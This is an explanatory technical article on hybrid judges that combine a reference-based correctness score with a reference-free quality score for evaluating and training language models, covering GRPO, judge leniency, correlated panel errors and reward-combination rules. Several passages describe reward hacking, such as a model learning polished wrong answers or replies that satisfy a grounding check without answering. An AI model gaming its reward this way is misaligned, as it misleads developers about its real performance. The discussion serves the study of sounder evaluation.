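# Hybrid judges: combining a reference-based correctness score with a reference-free quality score

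## What is a hybrid judge?

A hybrid judge automatically scores a language model's answers, combining two scores for each answer into one. The first measures correctness by comparing the answer with a reference the developers trust, such as an answer key. The second rates qualities like clarity, relevance and style without using a reference.

Models write far more than people can check, so grading has moved to software, and increasingly to other language models. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that experts needed substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs for each of the paper's datasets, while a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. A *judge* is any program or model that scores a model's answer, from a ten-line script that compares two numbers to a large language model working from a page of grading instructions.

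### What the scores are for

Take a factual question: what is the boiling point, in degrees Celsius, of the chemical triphosgene? It comes from FACTS Parametric, a test of factual recall from Google. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give 206 °C as the answer and accept anything from 203 to 206. Here are four possible replies, made up for illustration:

- Correct and plain: "206"
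- Correct and well written: "Triphosgene boils at about 206 °C, a little over twice the boiling point of water on the Celsius scale."
- Wrong and polished: "Triphosgene boils at about 106 °C, only a few degrees above the boiling point of water."
- Wrong and poor: "its like 106 i think, chemicals mostly boil somewhere round there"

To compare two models, an evaluator asks both the same questions, has a judge score every answer, and averages the scores. In FACTS Parametric, the judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which receives the question, the official answer and the model's reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. The main score is the percentage labeled correct. Even with a fixed answer key, the way the labels are combined can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on plain accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer far more often,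 and when each model was scored only on the questions it attempted, GPT-5 led 64.3% to 58.2%.

Judges also work inside training. In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, the judge's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. Much of the work on hybrid judges uses one such algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this:

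1. Sample a group of answers to the same question from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each answer with the judge.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's *advantage*.
5. Update the model. Every word-piece in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every word-piece in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one step can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

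Suppose the four boiling-point answers are the group, and the judge gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1.

Each answer's advantage is relative to its group, so if all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when *k* out of *G* answers are correct, the strength of the update is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is the standard deviation of the scores. It is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when the group is unanimous. On a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, they calculated that 44% of groups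 of eight would be unanimous. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight answers will be wrong about two times in three.

Later variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same score.

### The correctness term and the quality term

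The 1s and 0s above are an example of a *correctness term*, written C, which is the part of a score that depends on comparing the answer with a *reference*. A reference is the material treated as true for scoring, and it can take several forms.

The simplest reference is an answer key, such as the one containing 206 °C. For longer tasks, it is often a source document. In FACTS Grounding, another part of the same suite, the model has to answer from a supplied text such as a financial report, and an answer passes the grounding check only if the text supports every claim that needs support. For triphosgene, the document might be a chemical supplier's data sheet. If no document is supplied, the judge can search for evidence to use as the reference. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a judge one claim and a set of Google search results and has it label the claim as supported, refuted,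 or lacking enough evidence. In *EAVer* (2026), the judge splits a whole answer into small claims and groups them by the person or thing they concern. It searches only for groups with at least one claim it has rated medium or low confidence. It judges claims in the other groups from its own memory, so a score of this type can rest on less evidence than it appears to.

A judge that only decides whether an answer matches the reference is a *verifier*. It can be a set of rules, such as a script that extracts the first number from each boiling-point answer and checks whether it is between 203 and 206. Both correct answers would pass. A cruder script that accepted only the exact string "206" would fail the well-written one, which is called a false negative.

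Rules also can't check many questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of real exam problems in maths had a single numerical answer that rules could check. For exam questions from many subjects, the figure was 45.4%. The paper instead has a language model compare the end of the answer with an expert's reference. The score is either the model's verdict, 1 or 0, or the probability it assigns to that verdict, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two quite different models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, agreed closely on the verdicts (a chance-corrected agreement above 0.86, where 1 is perfect), which is encouraging, though both could still be wrong.

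The *quality term*, Q, is the part of the score that the judge gives without a reference. Q commonly comes either from a language model asked to rate the answer against a list of criteria, given the question, or from a *reward model*, which is trained to output a single number for quality. The training data for a reward model usually consists of pairs, each with a better answer and a worse one. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where *r* is the model's score and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. This loss gets smaller as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse one's.

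A score is a quality term if the judge receives no reference answer when it scores, even if reference answers were used to train it. The reward model in Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), for example, was trained on 618,000 maths problems with six answers each, and the answers labelled "better" were those whose final result matched the key. But the model has no key when it scores a new answer, so it can give a wrong answer a high score.

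Suppose a quality judge rates the four boiling-point answers from 0 to 1. The ratings below are invented, and the advantages are calculated from them using GRPO.

| Answer | C | Advantage if C is the reward | Q | Advantage if Q is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | +1.00 | 0.4 | −0.51 |
| Correct and well written | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +0.95 |
| Wrong and polished | 0 | −1.00 | 0.9 | +0.95 |
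| Wrong and poor | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

The verifier gives both correct answers the top score and both wrong answers the bottom score. The quality judge gives the well-written correct answer and the polished wrong one the same score, and scores the bare "206" below both. If we train on Q alone, this step makes the false 106 °C more likely and the correct but curt answer less likely.

Whether a real judge would be misled depends on whether the judge model can recall the boiling point. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five strong open models had all failed to answer correctly from memory, so a judge of similar strength probably couldn't recall it, though a stronger one might.

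Two papers offer some evidence on how judges behave without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tried 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings shifted from one run to the next and bunched near the top of the scale, since most answers look strong in isolation. *From Text to Voice* (2026) ran its judges with and without the official answer, on a task where speech models had to issue commands to other software. All three speech models scored higher when the judge lacked the official answer, but their order stayed broadly the same. So a quality score may be good enough for ranking models, though three models is little evidence. Training depends on ranking individual answers to the same question, which is harder.

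A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward without getting better at what the designers wanted. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), it does this by exploiting gaps or quirks in the scoring. A model that learned to write confident sentences about 106 °C would be hacking Q. A model can also hack the correctness term. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The source document fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't tell the user why revenue fell.

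### Three designs that are easy to mix up

A **grounded judge** is a single judge that receives the reference together with the answer and returns one score. Kumar and colleagues show what the reference adds with an example in which an AI assistant was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it also saw the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In a larger test of this type with three judge models, supplying the source raised balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) from at most 0.587 to at least 0.775. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source.

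Grounded judges can also grade general helpfulness. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to pick the better of two answers and measured how often they agreed with human annotators. Average agreement was 73.7% with no reference. It rose to 79.1% when the prompt included a reference answer, usually written by GPT-4o, and explained how to use it. With an older prompt that supplied a reference but little explanation, agreement was only 74.0%, which suggests that much of the gain came from the instructions.

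On the boiling-point question, such a judge should rank both correct answers above both wrong ones, and the polished wrong answer above the poor one. The order of the two correct answers is harder to predict. In their prompt, Shi and colleagues ask for factual accuracy and brevity and discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so the bare "206" might well beat the sentence about water. Accuracy and style both affect the verdict, and there is no way to tell from it how much each one counted.

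Putting a reference in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the official answers for different ones and found that even strong judges often failed to grade by the new answer when it conflicted with their training. If the key listed 106 °C, a judge that follows instructions would have to pass the polished wrong answer, but many would not. The type of reference matters too. Kumar and colleagues found that placing a correct reference summary beside the original news article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. However, a reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

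An **input-flexible metric** is a single model that can score with or without a reference. These are common in machine translation, where "reference" means a human translation of the same sentence. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained one on examples of both types and call it "hybrid", which can be confusing because it still produces only one score per translation. The reference made only a small difference. On English-to-German sentences, the model agreed with human rankings of translation pairs 55.45% of the time with a reference and 54.83% without. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) also uses "hybrid" for metrics that take both the original sentence and a reference, and examines which of the two determines the score when they conflict. Given the boiling-point answers and the key, an input-flexible metric should rank the answers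 roughly as a grounded judge does. Without the key, it is a quality judge, with the same tendency to overrate polished errors.

From here on, a **hybrid judge** means a judge that computes C and Q separately and then combines them. For the boiling-point answers, it starts with both score columns of the table, and its ranking depends on the rule that combines them. Keeping the scores separate until then lets a developer inspect each one and decide how much it should count.

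The idea dates back at least to 2017, when *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues) introduced a metric for dialogue systems that combined a reply's similarity to a human reply with its fit to the preceding message. Language model training adopted the idea later. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) used a verifier and a reward model together as the reward for GRPO, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studied the combination itself.

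## Why is one score not enough?

Reference-based and reference-free judges both make many mistakes when they work alone, and the mistakes are mostly different. Judges without a reference often accept wrong answers, while those with a good reference seldom do but reject correct answers that the reference leaves out. This is the reason to take on the extra work of a hybrid judge, which involves obtaining a reference, running two judges and choosing a rule for combining their scores.

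### Without a reference, judges accept wrong answers

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured both kinds of mistake on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A typical question asks for the median of some property across a group of devices. The official answers are calculated from a database of 45,441 device records, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems, all built on the same small model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges marked every answer under three conditions: with the official answer, with the passages and database results that the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer.

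| Judge | What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Official answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Official answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Official answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
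| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus 5.5, a strong recent model, judged answers almost perfectly when it had the official answer. Without any reference, it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, as well as accepting some wrong ones. Its wrong acceptances were concentrated in one of the six systems, which could write and run database queries. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, against 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Some of these errors can't be detected from the answer alone. If a query computes a mean when the question asked for a median, the result still looks like a reasonable number.

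The small judges did much worse and also got the ranking wrong. Both ranked the system with no retrieval first, although its true accuracy was 4.2%, the lowest of the six. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers. This result is worse than the speech-model comparison in the previous section, where the order of three models stayed the same without the official answers.

The simplest explanation for why judges accept so much is that a judge cannot mark a question it could not have answered itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Their test set, BFF-Bench, has 160 business and finance questions, which financial professionals wrote from scratch along with the reference answers. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each of the next two Marches. The task is to find the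 lease expense for the first year's accounts. The answer is $7,875, nine months' share of the total, even though the company has paid only $3,000 by then. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rule could easily accept a tidy explanation of why the expense is $3,000.

Six models answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Human annotators marked all 1,200 answers, and five of the models then served as judges. Because the judges had answered the same questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table below shows the chance-corrected agreement (0 is chance level) between two of the judges and the humans when picking the correct answer out of two.

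| Judge | Reference | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| | The judge's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| | Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| | The judge's own answer | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| | Expert's answer | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a decent judge of questions it could answer and a poor judge of the rest. Having it write its own answer key first made things worse on the hard questions, because the key was then wrong as well. The expert's answer closed most of the gap. It also let Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, outperform GPT-4o working without a reference. (The two judges failed on different questions, so the right-hand column doesn't compare them on identical material, but Krumdick and colleagues found the same advantage on the same set of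 answers.)

It mattered more that the reference was correct than that the expert wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o got right, the judges' average agreement with humans was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that humans had checked, and 0.69 with the expert's answer. This helps anyone who needs thousands of references, since checking a model's answer is usually quicker than writing one.

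These judges are old by now, but newer work has found similar results. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran two sets of experiments in three languages. The calibration experiments assessed how much the judge model knew about the task it was marking. The sensitivity experiments added the reference answer at different positions in the prompt and recorded how the verdicts changed. Without the reference, the judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding it flipped up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with human annotations on a subset of the answers, which suggests that the reference made the verdicts more accurate. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before trusting it without them. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a similar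 "strong positive bias" in judges that assessed feedback on students' faulty programs.

Leniency matters more when the score is a training reward, because it encourages the reward hacking that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes.

### A vote does not help if the judges share the mistake

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts 10.4% of wrong answers, and all three accept 0.8%. But if all three accept the same wrong answers, the panel accepts 20%, the same as one judge. Those votes are also unanimous, so sending split votes to a human would catch none of the errors.

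*JuryProbe* (2026) measured how close real panels come to the bad case. Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number in some and a name in others. Three small open models from different companies then voted on whether each claim was true.

When a number had changed, the majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims and only 58.1% of the true ones, which is not much better than chance. To rule out the possibility that the claims were too hard, Zhou and Lin looked at the 214 false claims that GPT-4o could detect. All three judges accepted 34 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be about 11.

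Zhou and Lin then gave the same three judges the same claims along with a trusted reference. The panel accepted every true claim and none of the false ones. This was an easy test because the reference contradicted the altered number or name. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims, with the abstract of a published paper as the reference. Unanimous acceptances fell from 10 to zero, although the judges' remaining individual errors overlapped somewhat.

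Larger judges did not solve the problem. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, voting without references, accepted 44 of the 190 false claims, compared with about 40 for the small panel. The votes were unanimous for 21 of those 44.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth:

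*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if φ is 0, and only one if φ is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only about 2.6.

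The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Sentences on which people disagree are hard for every model, but differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

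Better judges may even share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known winners. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still slightly more accurate, at 93.3%. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right only 91.5% of the time because the extra independence came from judges that were often wrong.

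Voting removes accidental errors, so a developer whose judge gives a different verdict on every run should probably use it. But voting can't produce a fact that is missing from all the judges, so somebody has to supply it in a reference.

### With a reference, judges reject correct answers

An answer key can omit correct answers that its writers didn't think of. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that exact matching against the key in short factual question answering rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, which a language model can recognise. Others were missing from the key, and a language model that grades only against the key can't recover those.

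Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that the dataset's reference-based labels counted as wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. Language model judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. In a larger sample, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks incorrect are correct. The opposite error affected only about 4% of the answers it marks correct.

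*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, shows the same imbalance. People checked a model's grading of GPT-4o's answers and found that the model had wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, or 15% of the correct ones. The wrongly rejected answers typically agreed with the official answer but were less specific, so these errors arguably reflect a disagreement about how specific an answer must be rather than a gap in the answer key.

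*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a case where the answer key was incomplete. A recording named two properties of something, but the key listed only one, and the judge marked every answer that named both as wrong. In an evaluation, this error lowers a model's score by a point, but when the score is used as a training reward, it teaches the model to leave out half of the answer. The researchers found the faulty key by reading the cases where the judge and a human disagreed, and corrected it.

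Some reference answers are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that came with their MT-Bench questions, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They also tested how wrong references affect judges by editing the experts' answers so that they looked the same but reached a false conclusion. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with humans was 0.21 with these altered references and 0.46 with no reference.

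References are still very useful for judging answers to questions with a single right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 for a judge with the reference answer and 0.645 for one with neither the answer nor any background material. Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer to such a question mostly repeats the reference.

Developers can fill some of the gaps by searching for evidence. FactForm, a grader built by Feng and colleagues, accepts any answer that matches the key. For other answers, it uses a short note of facts retrieved using only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence the search. On new questions, a correct answer lost 0.082 points on average, down from 0.198 with the strongest judge that had only the key. FactForm was also somewhat more lenient with wrong answers, whose average score rose from 0.027 to 0.073.

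But retrieved evidence has gaps too. In the solar cell study, giving Opus the retrieved material hardly changed its error rates, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. Zhou and Lin had a related problem when they replaced their trusted references with the results of a basic keyword search. A scientific claim now had to pass the panel twice, first without any text and then with the single sentence that the search returned. The share of false claims that the panel accepted fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the share of true claims it accepted also halved, from 59.5% to 29.5%. The search had probably missed the right sentence for most claims, and the judges treated the lack of support as a reason to reject.

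### Some judges overrule the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* tests whether a judge follows the reference it is given. In one example, the reference answer to a question about goalkeepers is Gianluigi Buffon. The experiment replaces it with either a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person, Joyce John II. It also uses two candidate answers, one that matches the original reference and one that matches the replacement. The judge sees each candidate with each reference, and should accept a candidate only if it matches the reference shown with it.

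With the original keys, nearly all of the 13 judges were close to perfect. With the random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, close to the 50% that a judge would score by rejecting every answer. Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the new key. Llama-3.3-70B fell to 36.2%, so it must also have accepted a fair number of answers that contradicted the key, presumably because they agreed with its own knowledge.

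Two other results support belief as the cause of the drop. When the replacement key was the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges were able to do the task. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is less reliable.

The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation of language model judges, but its results leave room for doubt. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same science questions. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version of the same model that reasons before it answers fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Larger models were not reliably better, so training in reasoning seems to be what helps. Changing the prompt was less effective. A stricter instruction narrowed GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while telling it to think step by step widened the drop to 66.2, apparently because the extra steps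 produced arguments against the key. This is probably a minor worry for a developer who uses a current reasoning model as the judge, but it's a bigger one for training runs that rely on a small, cheap judge to score millions of answers.

A judge that overrules the answer key gives the right verdict when the key is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do this with the falsified answers. But the same habit makes a judge reject a correct key that is surprising or newer than its training data. The correctness term then depends partly on the key and partly on the judge's own answer to the question, and readers can't separate the two from the score alone.

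### What a hybrid can repair

The quality judge gave 0.9 to the polished answer that puts the boiling point of triphosgene at 106 °C. In a hybrid, only the correctness score of 0 counts against that answer. If the judge model has not learned the boiling point, a better prompt won't supply it, and neither will a panel of similar models. On hard questions, a hybrid therefore depends on its reference to keep wrong answers out.

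A correct answer that the key omits gets 0 for correctness, though a high quality score might raise its total. But the polished wrong answer also gets 0 for correctness and a high quality score, so its total would rise too. The quality score can separate the two only if the judge model can answer the question itself. GPT-4o's agreement with humans was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't, which gives a rough idea of when to expect that. When the judge can't answer the question, the omission in the key still distorts the hybrid score, and the sensible repair is to fix the key or add evidence.

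A quality judge can be more useful for errors that are visible in the answer itself. Zhou and Lin tested their panel on 300 claims that contradicted themselves. With trusted references, the panel accepted 42 of them, perhaps because the judges mostly compared each claim with the reference and gave little attention to whether it made sense. Without references, the majority accepted only 4. The judges without references tended to reject claims in general, including almost half of the true ones in this test, so the result overstates how well they detect contradictions. Still, a judge needs no outside facts to spot a contradiction, and a correctness score can miss it.

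Using one model for both scores weakens a hybrid judge. If the model has the wrong boiling point for triphosgene, say 106 °C, it will give that answer too high a quality score, and the swapped-key experiments suggest that it might also mark the answer correct. A script that checks for a number between 203 and 206 would not make this error. When a question allows it, pairing the quality judge with a rule-based verifier therefore gives more independent scores than pairing it with a second language model, though verifiers also make errors.

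The errors of a lenient term and a strict term can cancel out in the average while individual answers are still misjudged. Something similar happened within a single judge in the solar cell study. With the retrieved material, Opus put the overall accuracy of the six systems at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted enough wrong ones to nearly offset them. An evaluator who needs only the average might accept this. But GRPO gives each answer its own advantage, so the model would become less likely to repeat the correct answers the judge rejected and more likely to repeat the wrong ones it accepted.

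## How are the two scores combined into one reward?

Developers mostly combine the two scores using one of four rules: a weighted sum, a product, a gate or a band. The choice matters most for wrong answers, because some rules reward a wrong answer for good writing while others give it nothing.

The formulas below assume that C is 0 or 1 and Q is between 0 and 1. The numbers in the gate come from *H²R* (2026), a method for training models on maths problems, and those in the band are illustrative.

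| Rule | Formula | A wrong answer earns | A correct answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wC + (1 − w)Q | 0 to 1 − w | w to 1 |
| Product | C × Q | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Gate | C × (0.6 + 0.4Q) | 0 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Band | 0.9C + 0.1Q | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Some gates instead pay correct answers a fixed bonus once Q passes a threshold, which is common in training for instruction following.

Here is how each rule scores the four answers about the boiling point of triphosgene. The quality ratings are new and, like the earlier ones, made up. This time the quality judge gives the polished wrong answer the highest rating.

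| Answer | C | Q | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.7 | Product | Gate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Correct and well written | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Wrong and polished | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wrong and poor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

### Weighted sums need a bounded quality score

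Under a weighted sum with weight w on correctness, good style can make up for an error. If a wrong answer's quality score is higher than a correct answer's by *d*, the wrong answer earns more when (1 − w)*d* > w, or w < *d*/(1 + *d*). The polished wrong answer scores 0.65 higher on quality than the plain correct one, so it earns more whenever w is below about 0.39. At w = 0.3, the wrong answer earns 0.67 and the correct one earns 0.51.

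When Q lies between 0 and 1, the lead can't exceed 1, so the formula gives a limit of 0.5. Any w above 0.5 gives every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one.

Many reward models have no upper or lower limit on their scores. Their training depends only on the difference between two scores, so nothing fixes the scale, and no correctness weight w below 1 guarantees that a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Even at w = 0.9, a wrong answer gets the higher reward if its quality score is more than 9 points higher.

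Developers can avoid this by mapping the scores to a fixed range first. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) do this when training chat models in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They subtract the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the chat model's answer, then apply the sigmoid function σ, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The drawback is that very good answers become hard to tell apart. An answer 5 points better than the reference gets 0.993, and one 10 points better gets 0.99995.

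### Products and gates give wrong answers nothing

The product and the gate both give 0 to every wrong answer, but they treat a correct answer with poor style differently. The difference is easier to see in the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the rewards:

| Answer | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.7 | Product | Gate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | −0.13 | +0.76 | +0.08 | +0.75 | +0.94 |
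| Correct and well written | +1.20 | +1.17 | +1.61 | +1.23 | +1.05 |
| Wrong and polished | +0.46 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| Wrong and poor | −1.53 | −1.28 | −0.84 | −0.99 | −1.08 |

With the product, the plain "206" gets a reward of 0.30, just above the group's average of 0.275, so training hardly encourages it. If the quality judge had given it 0.2, its reward would have been below average, and training would have made a correct answer less likely even though half the group was wrong. The gate avoids this here because it gives any correct answer at least 0.6.

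The gate is also a product, with the quality score rescaled to run from 0.6 to 1. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) similarly scores a model's reasoning for several kinds of fault. For each kind, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λ*r*, where *r* is the share of steps with that fault and λ is less than 1. This prevents any single fault from reducing the reward to zero, as it could in a plain product.

Multiplying the two scores also requires a quality score that is never negative. Otherwise, training can penalise the model for being correct, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way*. With a raw reward-model score of −2, a correct answer would earn −2, while a wrong one would earn 0.

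A rule that always ranks correct answers above wrong ones can still give a less accurate model a higher average reward. Damani and colleagues show that when the two scores are multiplied, a model's average reward is its pass rate times the average quality of its correct answers. A model that is right 90% of the time with an average quality of 0.5 gets 0.45, while one that is right 60% of the time with an average quality of 0.8 gets 0.48. The gate gives the more accurate model the higher reward, 0.72 against 0.55, because quality has less effect on the reward for a correct answer.

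*EnGRICH* (2026) trains judges with a gated reward that gives a correct verdict between 1 and 1 + λ and a wrong verdict 0. The paper proves that a correct verdict always scores at least 1 more than a wrong one, but notes that maximising this reward does not necessarily maximise accuracy.

The problem arises only when accuracy and quality conflict. A model can learn to state a boiling point both correctly and clearly. In a long answer, though, each extra sentence of explanation may raise the quality score but also adds a chance of error.

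### Bands let quality reorder answers within a class

The band gives correct answers a reward between 0.9 and 1 and wrong answers at most 0.1, so quality only changes the order of answers that are equally correct. Quality has little influence in a group with both correct and wrong answers, where the well-written correct answer gets an advantage of +1.05 and the plain one gets +0.94.

The band in the table is also a weighted sum with w = 0.9. When C is 0 or 1 and Q has a fixed range, banding and a weighted sum may be the same rule. When Q is unbounded, banding also has to rescale it. *Hybrid Reinforcement*, for example, rescales the reward model's scores within each correctness class to fit the band. A small, capped penalty for poor quality works in much the same way as banding.

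### When every answer in a group is wrong

On hard questions, all the answers in a GRPO group are often wrong. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and the quality judge scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The product and the gate give every answer a reward of 0, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under a weighted sum, only quality separates the rewards, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Differences of 0.01 in quality, which are probably noise, produce advantages comparable in size to the +1 and −1 that separated right from wrong answers in the earlier example, where C was the only reward.

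Raising w doesn't help, because GRPO divides the differences between the rewards by their standard deviation, and raising w shrinks both by the same factor. A sum with w = 0.99 therefore gives this group the same advantages as training on Q alone, and so does a very narrow band.

Li and colleagues derive the general formulas. Their second score measures length, but the algebra is the same for any quality score. For a sum C + λQ, an answer's advantage is

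[(C − mean C) + λ(Q − mean Q)] / standard deviation of the rewards

and for a product C × Q it is

[C(Q − mean Q) + mean Q × (C − mean C) − cov(C, Q)] / standard deviation of the rewards

where the means and the covariance, cov(C, Q), are those of the group. In the sum, quality has the same pull on every answer, even if all the values of C are equal. In the product, the answer's own C multiplies its quality deviation. Quality therefore can't separate one wrong answer from another, and all the wrong answers in a group get the same advantage.

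A developer might still want a signal from these groups, because a long maths solution with one slip is closer to being right than a guess. A quality judge that can detect this difference could help the model improve before it ever solves the problem. But judges without a reference are least reliable on questions they can't answer themselves, and the model in training often can't answer those either. In the boiling point example, a well-written answer of 106 °C is just as wrong as a clumsy one.

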